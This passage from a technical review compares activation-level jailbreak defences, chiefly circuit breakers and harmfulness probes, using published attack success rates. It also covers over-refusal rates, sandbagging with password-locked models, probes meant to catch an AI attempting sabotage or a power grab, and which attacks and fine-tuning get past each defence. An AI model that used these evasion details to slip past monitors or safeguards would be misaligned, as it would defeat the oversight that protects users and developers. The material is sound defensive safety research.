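As with RR, the developer computes this loss at a chosen layer and updates the layers below it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the gradients run backwards from the chosen layer, so earlier layers can help produce the required activation. According to *An Adversarial Perspective*, RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the activations for all later tokens.

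RMU's main inconvenience is that the constant c needs a lot of tuning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the length of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces the purely random direction with a vector of +1s and −1s and applies it mainly to selected features. RR does not use a target.

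*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) drops the training as well. Its method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point.

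### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested RR on plain harmful requests and nine attacks, drawn from HarmBench and elsewhere. RR reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across all ten from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the remaining rates. R2D2 is a Mistral model adversarially trained against the GCG attack, and Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations.

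| Attack | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the plain request | 16.5% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Prompts written by people | 14.2% | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 21.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts from a tree search, reused (TAP-T) | 68.7% | 17.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Prompts written by another model (PAIR) | 59.9% | 23.3% | 7.5% | 0% |
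| Optimised strings (GCG) | 7.8% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Translation into six languages | 4.7% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Prefilled answers | 46.9% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Altered input embeddings | 46.3% | 15.7% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Steering the activations | 30.7% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 0% |

R2D2 did better than RR against the attack in its own training data and against translated requests, but clearly worse against every other attack. Prefilling almost stopped working against RR, as expected, because RR trains on harmful answers without their requests. On Mistral, RR was weakest against PAIR and TAP-T, which both use fluent prompts written by a language model. These prompts often put the request in an unusual setting, so the answers may look less like the blunt harmful text in the circuit-breaker set. Zou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

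Circuit breakers reduced ordinary performance only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00, while R2D2 scored only 6.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't change for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. Refusals of harmless WildChat requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and nearly tripled on Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Later studies with harder harmless prompts found that over-refusal was a larger problem. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which still uses circuit breakers as a baseline, describes their defence as surprisingly strong and lists over-refusal as their weakness.

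Cygnet's reported results are better still. Its average ASR is 0.8%, and its scores of 8.21 on MT-Bench and 71.9 on the knowledge tests are both higher than the original Llama-3's. Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, though the averages imply a factor of nearly 50. Cygnet combines several methods, so its scores don't show how much RR contributed.

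The developers ran these tests themselves and chose the training settings by checking fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Others have since repeated some of the tests with the published models. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that RR reduced the success of GCG on Llama-3-8B from 31% to 3%, which agrees well with the original paper. In contrast, *From Detection to Refusal* reports that on 100 GCG prompts, circuit breakers lowered the share of safe answers from Llama-3 from 84% to 65%, although they raised it from 44% to 74% on Mistral. The Llama-3 drop carries less weight than the two results that agree, because it is unexplained and the test used only 100 prompts and a different judge, but it does suggest that the benefit varies with the choice of attack prompts.

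The choice of judge matters more for circuit breakers than for most defences, because a model with circuit breakers can begin a harmful answer and then become incoherent. When Simko and colleagues attacked the RR model through its input embeddings, the HarmBench judge counted 90% of the attacks as successful, while StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer really is, counted 29%. The researchers found that the HarmBench judge tends to rely on an answer's first tokens, even if the rest is incoherent, so the 90% includes many answers that would be useless to an attacker.

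### Images and agents

Zou and colleagues also applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They used 133 harmful requests with accompanying pictures and altered the pixels in each picture by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255 to make the model comply. The model complied with 91.0% of the altered inputs when it had no defence, 96.2% when it was instructed to refuse unsafe requests, and 14.3% with RR. RR hardly changed the model's scores on two tests of visual ability. It doesn't make the model better at recognising altered images. An attacker can still make the model mistake a cat for a dog, because that mistake involves no harmful text.

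The test for agents (models that take actions by calling software functions) used 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3-8B complied with 58% of them, and with 82% when it was forced to begin its answer with a function call. Representation rerouting (RR) cut these rates to 8% and 14%, and the model's score on an ordinary test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. The agent model's training included harmful function calls, so these results don't show how well the text-only version of RR transfers to agents.

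### Which parts of the recipe matter

Zou and colleagues tested what each ingredient contributes by training versions of the model without it and averaging the ASR over six attacks. Llama-3's average was 2.5% with the full recipe and 5.8% without the harmful answers whose requests had been removed. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered the average to 0.6%, but it also damaged the model's general abilities. A developer can therefore get a more robust model than the published one by accepting a less capable assistant.

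The choice of loss had less consistent effects. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss failed to converge. A loss that draws a new random vector with positive entries at each step worked, with an average ASR of 9.7%, but a similar one with entries centred on zero failed. On Mistral, both RMU's loss (2.8%) and the positive random vectors (6.1%) gave a lower ASR than RR's cosine loss (7.0%). Both reduced the model's ability more, with RMU's loss scoring 7.1 on MT-Bench against 7.5 for RR. The cosine loss seems more dependable, since it trained well on both models and reduced ability the least, although it didn't give the most protection on Mistral.

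In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with RMU and RR on the same data and found much the same pattern. RMU was slightly more robust than RR on Mistral and slightly less robust on Llama-3. But RMU lowered both models' average score on eight ability tests by about 12 points, whereas RR lowered it by less than one point.

Zou and colleagues also tested how far protection against one kind of harm extends to others. They divided the harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted requests in its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, also protected against other kinds of harm, but training on cybercrime did so much less. On Mistral, the protection extended more evenly across categories.

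This experiment qualifies the claim that RR is "attack-agnostic". The developer still has to anticipate the kinds of harm, though not the attacker's method, because the protection is weaker for harmful content that differs from the training examples. Wording also makes some difference. Simko and colleagues translated harmful texts into five languages or randomised their capital letters, and measured how far RR moved the activations. For the worst-affected variant of each text, the shift was on average 49% or 63% as large as for the plain English version, depending on the measure of distance.

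### What changes inside the model

Zou and colleagues compared the activations of the original and retrained models on a few prefilled answers. In one, the researchers supplied an opening that promised instructions for making methamphetamine and ended with the first words of step 1. At layer 5, the two models' activations stayed almost the same. From layer 10, the first layer with a rerouting loss, their cosine similarity fell sharply during the supplied words, so the circuit breaker had acted before the model generated anything.

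Training also greatly increased the norm of the activations on harmful text, although the two losses directly control only their direction there. For an opening about making a bomb, the increase was clear at layer 20 but slight at layer 10. It may have happened because the retain set constrains activations only on ordinary text.

When the circuit breaker takes effect depends on how the request is worded. When the researchers spelled the drug's name with hyphens between the letters, the Mistral model's activations changed only after it had begun to write. The cosine similarity then fell only slightly, while the length of the activations in later layers rose steeply. In such cases the model has to produce some harmful text before its processing resembles the training examples closely enough to trigger the circuit breaker, so it might finish a short harmful answer first.

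These observations come from a handful of prompts, but they match the design, with little change below layer 10 and large changes above it. Changes this large are easy to detect, so an operator could use a probe to detect when the circuit breaker has acted and replace the nonsense with a clear refusal.

### Later variants

Researchers have mostly modified RR by adding requirements on where activations should go. X-Boundary keeps both of RR's losses and adds a third for borderline harmless requests, such as a question about how a drug damages the body. Lu and colleagues found that the activations on such requests often lie among those on harmful text, so a circuit breaker disrupts both. Their extra loss is

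$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r'(x_{\text{refusal}}),\, r(x_{\text{borderline}}))\big),$$

which pushes the activations on refusals to right angles with those on borderline harmless text. It uses refusals as a stand-in for harmful text because of the researchers' view that harmful activations end up there.

They tested the method on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker works towards the harmful request over several messages. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single exchanges. With multi-turn examples in the training data, RR and X-Boundary both reduced the success rate of one such attack on Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. However, Llama-3 refused 23.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest with RR and 8.4% with X-Boundary, compared with 6.8% for the original model. On Mistral, the difference was larger (45.2% with RR and 19.2% with X-Boundary), but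 attacks succeeded slightly more often with X-Boundary. Much of RR's over-refusal therefore seems to come from the lack of borderline examples and of a loss that separates them from harmful ones, rather than from rerouting itself.

RepBend (Yousefpour et al.) replaces the cosine with straight-line distance. It rewards the model for moving its activations on harmful text as far as possible from the original ones and penalises movement on safe text. A third term makes the activations on different harmful requests resemble one another, so that the model gives a consistent refusal instead of random text. A fourth keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to the original model's. Over eight tests, RepBend's average ASR was 3.3% on Mistral-7B and 3.1% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 11.7% and 8.0% for the published RR models.

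Unlike the cosine, a distance has no upper limit, so RepBend can keep reducing its loss indefinitely by pushing harmful activations further away. Simko and colleagues point out that developers therefore have to decide carefully when to stop. Yousefpour and colleagues themselves report that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights on the loss terms.

Simko and colleagues went further in the same direction with a triplet loss, which compares distances instead of maximising or minimising them. For an activation a, a positive example p that it should resemble and a negative example n that it should not, the loss is

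$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. For harmful text, p is the average of the new harmful activations and n is the original activation on the same text. For harmless text, p is the original activation and n is that same average of new harmful activations. Simko and colleagues prove that the losses of RR and RepBend are simplified special cases of this loss. RR's loss has no term that separates harmless activations from harmful ones or groups the harmful ones together.

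Another version inserts a small attacking network between two of the model's layers during training. This network learns to shift the activations so that the model produces harmful answers, and the defence trains on the shifted activations. The table gives the results on Llama-3-8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger form of GCG, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Altered embeddings, HarmBench judge | Altered embeddings, StrongREJECT | GSM8K score |
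|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| RR | 14% | 90% | 29% | 75% |
| RepBend | 11% | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Triplet | 0% | 66% | 12% | 74% |
| Triplet with attacking network | 4% | 76% | 5% | 75% |

RepBend looks much weaker here than in its developers' paper. They reported that attacks on the embeddings succeeded only 3.3% of the time on Llama-3, but Simko and colleagues tried six versions of the attack on each request and kept the most harmful result. RepBend's mathematics score also fell, whereas its developers reported almost no loss of ability. Differences in how the two groups ran the tests may explain part of this discrepancy.

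The triplet results warrant the same caution because they also come from the method's own developers, who tested 80 requests with REINFORCE-GCG and 41 with the embedding attack. Training with the attacking network took up to 12 hours on an H200, whereas RR took 20 minutes on an A100, an older processor.

All of these methods were designed for models that answer directly. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, which an attacker may be able to replace. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a related defence that trains the activations at the point where the model's turn begins, before any reasoning. When the researchers gave the defended model a planted chain of thought that concluded in favour of complying, it still refused, whereas a model trained on complete reasoning texts and answers often followed the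 planted reasoning. This defence secures the decision about whether to comply before the answer starts, while RR is meant to work even after that decision has gone wrong.

### Is the harmful ability gone?

Zou and colleagues described circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) presents evidence that the ability remains in the model and that representation rerouting (RR), Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker method, only blocks access to it.

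They worked with password-locked models, which researchers train to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Such models imitate sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The researchers located a direction v in the activations that separated the locked state from the unlocked one. They then replaced each activation h with

$$h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v,$$

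which removes the current amount of v and inserts t*, the amount found in the unlocked state. On ordinary password locks this recovered between 94% and 101% of the missing accuracy across eleven models.

They then applied RR on top of a lock, so that it rerouted the activations whenever the password was absent. The edit that had recovered 99% on the plain lock now recovered nothing (−11%). More elaborate edits also failed, including one that almost exactly restored the unlocked value along the direction v. The adapters reroute the activations each time the model runs, so later layers undo a correction made at an earlier one.

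The model still had the knowledge, however. With the password, its accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original level, and removing the RR adapters restored the plain lock. This evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions and artificially locked models, not harmful answers and jailbreaks, but it fits how RR works. The adapters change how the model processes certain text, and neither of the two losses requires the underlying weights to lose information.

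A test on another group's published model shows that multiple-choice scores can overstate how much the edit undoes RR. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the missing accuracy when the researchers scored only the model's choice of answer. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. RR had left the choice of a single letter largely recoverable but still disrupted the longer text that someone seeking detailed instructions would need.

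The difference between blocking and erasing may not matter much for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because users can't remove the adapters. It does matter when the weights are published, because an attacker can try to retrain the model. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the missing accuracy in the experiment by Le and colleagues, but Yousefpour and colleagues found that a model trained with RepBend, a method closely related to RR, relearned harmful content after fine-tuning on unsafe data. If the original model is also public, as with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, an attacker can download the version without a circuit breaker.

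## How does a probe detect and stop a jailbreak?

To build a probe, a developer runs the unmodified model over example texts, records its activations and trains a small classifier on them. The developer also chooses which layer to use, which tokens to score, how to combine the token scores into a single score, and the score at which the system acts.

### Three kinds of probe

Let h be the activation at one layer and one token, μ₁ the average activation on harmful training texts, and μ₀ the average on harmless ones. A mean-difference probe needs only these averages. Its score is

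$$s(h)=\frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert_2\,\lVert h\rVert_2},\qquad v=\mu_1-\mu_0 .$$

This is the cosine similarity used in RR's loss, here measured between a new activation and the direction from harmless to harmful text. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues used it as the simplest of several probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024).

The weakness of a difference-of-means probe is that it ignores how much individual texts vary. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 2 on average in dimension A, where individual texts vary by about 10, and by 1 in dimension B, where texts vary by only 0.1. The difference vector gives A twice the weight of B, so the two groups' average scores differ by 5, while individual scores vary by about 20. A probe that used only B would separate the groups almost perfectly.

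Logistic regression can find such a solution because training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on individual examples. The probe outputs a probability,

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 ,$$

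where y_i is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. A probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, so with fewer training examples than that it can usually separate them perfectly, even if somebody assigns the labels at random. Regularisation discourages this kind of memorisation.

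Developers differ widely in how much of it they use. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, kept the default of a standard software library. Fabien Roger (2023), in *Coup probes*, an early proposal to monitor a model's outputs with probes, made it a thousand times stronger. Roger also showed that very strong regularisation turns logistic regression into a mean-difference probe. If λ is large, the weights stay near zero, where log(1 + e^(−z)) is close to log 2 − z/2. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the minimum is then at

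$$w\approx\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{4\lambda},$$

which points in the same direction as v.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it computes

$$p(h)=\sigma\big(u\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah+c)+b\big).$$

Each row of the matrix A produces a weighted sum of the activation, ReLU sets negative sums to zero, and u combines the rest. The MLP can therefore respond to several different patterns, whereas the other two probes each use a single direction. Bailey and colleagues' MLP had 64 hidden units and about 262,000 parameters, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) had 12.6 million parameters, still less than 0.2% of the size of the model they monitored.

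### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer makes little difference when a probe is tested on prompts similar to its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of Llama-3.1-8B. All three classified about 98% or more of the test prompts correctly when these came from the same collections as the training prompts. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts that the probes had not trained on, the first-layer probe detected 23%, the middle-layer probe 32% and the last-layer probe 42%. On two other models, the middle layer did best.

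Fomin found no layer that was best for every type of attack. A probe on layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more accurate than one on layer 31, the last (82.3% against 81.8%), but the order changed between datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) recommends a layer about two thirds of the way up, although the layer it names for Llama-3.1-8B is again the last. A developer can avoid the choice by training a probe on each of many layers and averaging the scores, as Bailey and colleagues did. Very early layers are best avoided, as the topic detector in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also suggests.

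### The prompt's last token or every token of the answer

A probe on the prompt lets the system refuse before the model writes anything. It usually takes one activation as input, from the prompt's last token. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so this activation can reflect the whole request.

The "last token" can mean either the end of the user's message or the end of the few tokens that chat software adds after it to mark where the model's turn begins. A developer can use the activation at either position. On harmful requests from HarmBench, Fomin measured an accuracy of 43% at the end of the message and 65% at the end of the added tokens. On LLMail, a collection of malicious emails, accuracy was 71% at the end of the message and 29% at the end of the added tokens.

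A probe on the answer scores every token the model generates. Bailey and colleagues trained theirs by supplying harmful answers to the model and recording the activations, so they did not have to jailbreak it first. Roger had suggested the same method for detecting when a model might itself attempt something catastrophic, such as planting a backdoor in its developer's software. Nobody has a collection of real attempts to train on, so he proposed that people write examples.

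Roger tested the idea on theft advice, which Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refuses to give. He trained the probe on 43 answers containing such advice and 1,000 ordinary examples, treating every token position in an answer as a separate example. At a threshold that produced 8 false alarms on 805 harmless answers, the probe caught all 46 test answers containing theft advice. It also caught most of them after he rewrote them as stories, removed the questions or translated them into French. A classifier built on BERT, a much smaller language model, caught none of the 32 French answers. Roger called the experiments quick and gave a 10% chance that some of the results were wrong, but the comparison illustrates how probes, unlike small text filters, can use information the large model has computed about a text, including in languages that a small filter handles badly.

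### From token scores to one verdict

The probe gives each token a score, and the system has to turn those scores into one decision about the whole answer. Averaging them works badly when only a small part of the answer is harmful. If 5 tokens in a 200-token answer score 0.9 and the other 195 score 0.05, the mean is (5 × 0.9 + 195 × 0.05) / 200, or about 0.07. That is hard to distinguish from the 0.05 of an entirely harmless answer, whereas the maximum score is 0.9.

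The drawback of the maximum is that a single stray score is enough to stop an answer. Such scores do occur. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) lists "say", "top" and "stopped" among the words to which its probes gave high harmfulness scores. If a probe wrongly flags a share p of harmless tokens, and these errors are independent, the share of harmless answers of n tokens that it stops is

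$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If the probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and the errors are independent, it stops 4.9% of harmless 500-token answers and 39% of harmless 5,000-token answers. To stop no more than 1% of harmless 500-token answers, it could wrongly flag only about one token in 50,000. In practice, errors tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens have related activations, so the same number of errors affects fewer answers. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole answers rather than calculate them from the rate per token.

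A compromise is to average the scores in a short window that slides along the answer, and take the highest average. The table compares the three rules on 200-token answers, with a ten-token window.

| Scores in the answer | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One stray token 0.9, the rest 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Five adjacent tokens 0.9, the rest 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

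The window distinguishes a short harmful passage from a stray token, which neither the mean nor the maximum does here. It works less well if the harmful tokens are spread out.

The rule can also be part of what the probe learns. In attention pooling, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a trained query vector q gives each token's activation a relevance score. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations:

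$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}},\qquad p=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_j \alpha_j h_j+b\Big).$$

Because the weights must add up to 1, each token's weight tends to shrink as the text gets longer. If one token has a relevance score of 5 and all the others have 0, it receives 43% of the weight in a text of 200 tokens, but only 1.5% in a text of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues also found that softmax weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs. One of their designs for Gemini therefore replaces the weighted average with the single highest-scoring token.

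*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides direct evidence on length, but for detecting false statements in long answers rather than jailbreaks. The maximum beat the mean in all six test conditions. On one model, its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points as the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The advantage may be smaller for jailbreaks, because harmful content may be less scattered than factual errors.

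### Setting the threshold, and what follows a flag

To set a threshold, the developer runs the complete system on harmless conversations and picks a value that only the permitted share of their final scores exceeds. For a 1% false positive rate and 1,000 conversations, that value lies just below the tenth-highest score. This requires no harmful examples, so the developer doesn't have to guess what attacks will look like.

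However, this estimate is rough with only 1,000 conversations. If the measured rate is 1%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Anthropic compares its detectors at a rate of 0.1%, where just one of the 1,000 conversations would determine the threshold, so the developer needs tens of thousands of conversations or more to set a threshold at that rate.

Real traffic may also differ from the harmless data. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmfulness score computed from a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the score wrongly flagged 5.7% of new harmless prompts. But on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts worded like them, a threshold set on other harmless text caught only 3% of the harmful prompts, while the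 ideal threshold would have caught 25%. The score's ranking of prompts worsened less than this gap suggests, so a developer could recover part of the loss by recalibrating the threshold on text of the new kind.

When a score crosses the threshold, the operator can replace the answer with a refusal, as HP does, or pass the conversation to a person or to a slower, more accurate classifier, as in a cascade. Roger wanted people to audit the most suspicious 1% of a model's actions before they took effect. He thought a company could accept this for an AI system that might try to seize power, but that customers of an ordinary chatbot would not tolerate a 1% false positive rate.

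False positives are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are jailbreaks, and a probe catches 95% of jailbreaks with a 1% false positive rate. It flags 95 jailbreaks and 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. An operator who refuses all flagged requests would mostly turn away ordinary users. Running a second check on the flagged conversations adds little overhead, because they make up only about 1% of traffic.

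When the probe scores the answer, the user may already have seen the text before the flag, because chatbots usually display text as the model writes it. The operator can hold back the latest part of the answer until the probe has scored it, which causes a short delay. A rule based on the average score over the full answer would require holding back the whole answer.

### How well probes catch ordinary jailbreaks

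Bailey and colleagues trained their probes on much the same data as RR, with harmful examples from the circuit-breaker training set and harmless ones from UltraChat and XSTest. None of the examples contained a jailbreak. To test the probes, the team attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct in seven ways and kept only the attacks that produced a harmful answer that an attacker could use. The table gives each probe's recall, the share of these successful jailbreaks it caught, at a 1% false positive rate.

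| Attack | Mean difference, prompt | Logistic, prompt | MLP, prompt | Mean difference, answer | Logistic, answer | MLP, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 16% | 92% | 96% | 64% | 96% | 97% |
| Prompts written by another model (PAIR) | 0.4% | 64% | 83% | 23% | 95% | 97% |
| Optimised readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
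| Several turns of conversation | 33% | 76% | 87% | 54% | 90% | 91% |
| Prefilled answers | 99% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous, including rare languages | 29% | 59% | 66% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Average | 40% | 84% | 90% | 72% | 95% | 96% |

Logistic regression and the MLP usually caught 90% or more of attacks, and they did best on the model's answers. Fluent prompts from the PAIR attack, which often present the request as creative writing, got past the logistic probe more than a third of the time when it was applied to the prompt, but less than 5% of the time when it was applied to the answer, since the answer still has to contain the harmful material. Mean differences did poorly, which shows that the direction between the two averages does not reliably indicate harm in disguised prompts. The MLP did only slightly better than logistic regression on answers, which suggests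 that a single well-chosen direction captures most of the information a probe can use there.

These probes averaged the scores of all answer tokens and still did well, presumably because the test answers were harmful throughout. A long, mostly harmless answer with one dangerous paragraph would be a harder test. The attack methods were absent from the training data, but the harmful requests and the harmless conversations came from the same collections as that data. The attackers also weren't trying to evade a probe.

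### Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, seem at first to contradict these results. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and trained probes on the prompts' last tokens. In an earlier version, Kirch, Field and Casper reported that a linear probe on Gemma-7B was 93% accurate on attack methods seen in training, and an MLP probe was 87% accurate. When they tested the probes on a method withheld from training, average accuracy fell to 64% and 59% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The 2025 version covers five models. Mean accuracy on unseen methods was typically below 70%, and for some methods the probes did worse than guessing.

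However, these probes had to predict whether the model would comply with a harmful request, not whether a request was harmful. Every prompt in the collection asked for something harmful, so a perfect harmfulness detector would flag them all and score 50% on Kirch and colleagues' balanced test sets. Whether an attack works depends on how it interacts with a particular model's training, and the results suggest that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, but a defender who blocks every harmful request does not need to predict which ones would have succeeded.

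Jailbreaks that succeed against a model can also be harder to detect. Luo and colleagues tested their harmfulness score on 100 harmful requests, before and after wrapping each in a jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. They also lowered the score's AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, from 0.936 to 0.803. The 27 successful attacks mostly had lower harmfulness scores than the 73 failures. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the score blocked 4 of the 27 successful attacks (14.8%), compared with 42.5% of those that would have failed anyway.

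A plausible explanation is that a jailbreak that hides the harm from the model weakens both the model's tendency to refuse and the signal the detector uses. Luo and colleagues hypothesise something similar. The model's internal data still contained useful information, since a classifier trained on the same data to predict outcomes ranked the successful attacks well (0.93). The classifier did less well on WildJailbreak (0.725), which fits Kirch and colleagues' finding that such predictors transfer poorly.

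The reversal is based on only 27 successful attacks, and the automatic judges often disagreed about what counted as a success, though the ranking was still reversed under a second judge. Bailey and colleagues' prompt probes did far better on jailbreaks that had all succeeded, so the reversal doesn't apply equally to every detector. Results from both studies support scoring the answer, because a detector that reads the prompt has to recognise harm where the attacker has tried hardest to hide it.

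### Harm or wording?

A probe with excellent test scores may have learned to detect something other than harm. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the last token's activation, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. It reached over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections, and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught as few as 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench.

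Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the test prompts with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words.

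This is strong evidence against those probes, but weaker evidence against probing in general. The training data paired harmful prompts with ordinary instructions and contained no harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, so a probe could separate the two by phrasing alone. Bailey and colleagues included XSTest in their training data, which makes that shortcut less useful. Wang and colleagues also tested only prompts. When they asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they could recognise harm even though the probes had failed to detect it.

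Fomin measured the effect with much broader training data, 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. In ordinary testing, a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When he held out each dataset from training and tested on it, the overall AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two tests was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier, given the raw activations, identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Since many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, a probe could score well just by recognising the source. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, didn't close the gap. Even so, 0.912 on unseen datasets is far better than the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues found with a single harmful collection, so variety in the training data clearly helps.

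Disguised text can make a detector appear to detect harm when it is only detecting the disguise, much as the blank borders of MNIST digits gave misleading results for image detectors. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts in base64 or a simple cipher, their score appeared to detect harm, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, but a simple measure of character variety reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the score's AUC dropped to about 0.5, which is chance level.

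David and Fomin tried to make the model's activations reflect more of its own judgement. Their system adds a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, takes the activation at the end of the instruction, and then discards the instruction so that it doesn't change the answer. On datasets not used in training, this improved the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with average gains per model of up to about 4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

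On two of the three models, the instruction worked just as well with the meaningless labels A and B as with "malicious" and "benign". Naming the real categories helped only at low false positive rates. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the probe detects harm itself. They also compare their recall at a 1% false positive rate with an earlier study's 43% on unfamiliar data. That 43% is far below the 95% that Bailey and colleagues measured on familiar kinds of text.

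## Which defence did better when both were trained on the same data?

In June 2024, Fabien Roger predicted with probability 0.7 that a good probe would match or beat circuit breakers given the same training data and tests. The circuit-breaker paper, which had just appeared, compared RR with refusal training and adversarial training but not with a probe. Roger had tried probes on a model's answers the year before, and he regretted that jailbreak researchers had paid them so little attention.

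His prediction would fail unless, within six months of the data's release, somebody found a probe that did at least as well as RR on every attack success rate (ASR) in the paper.

### Roger's argument and the reply

A circuit breaker disrupts harmful text but not ordinary text, so a model with one must somehow distinguish the two. The only plausible mechanism Roger could think of is that the model classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless and scrambles its own activations if the prompt is harmful. If so, a developer should be able to train an accurate probe at around the same layers and use it to stop harmful answers.

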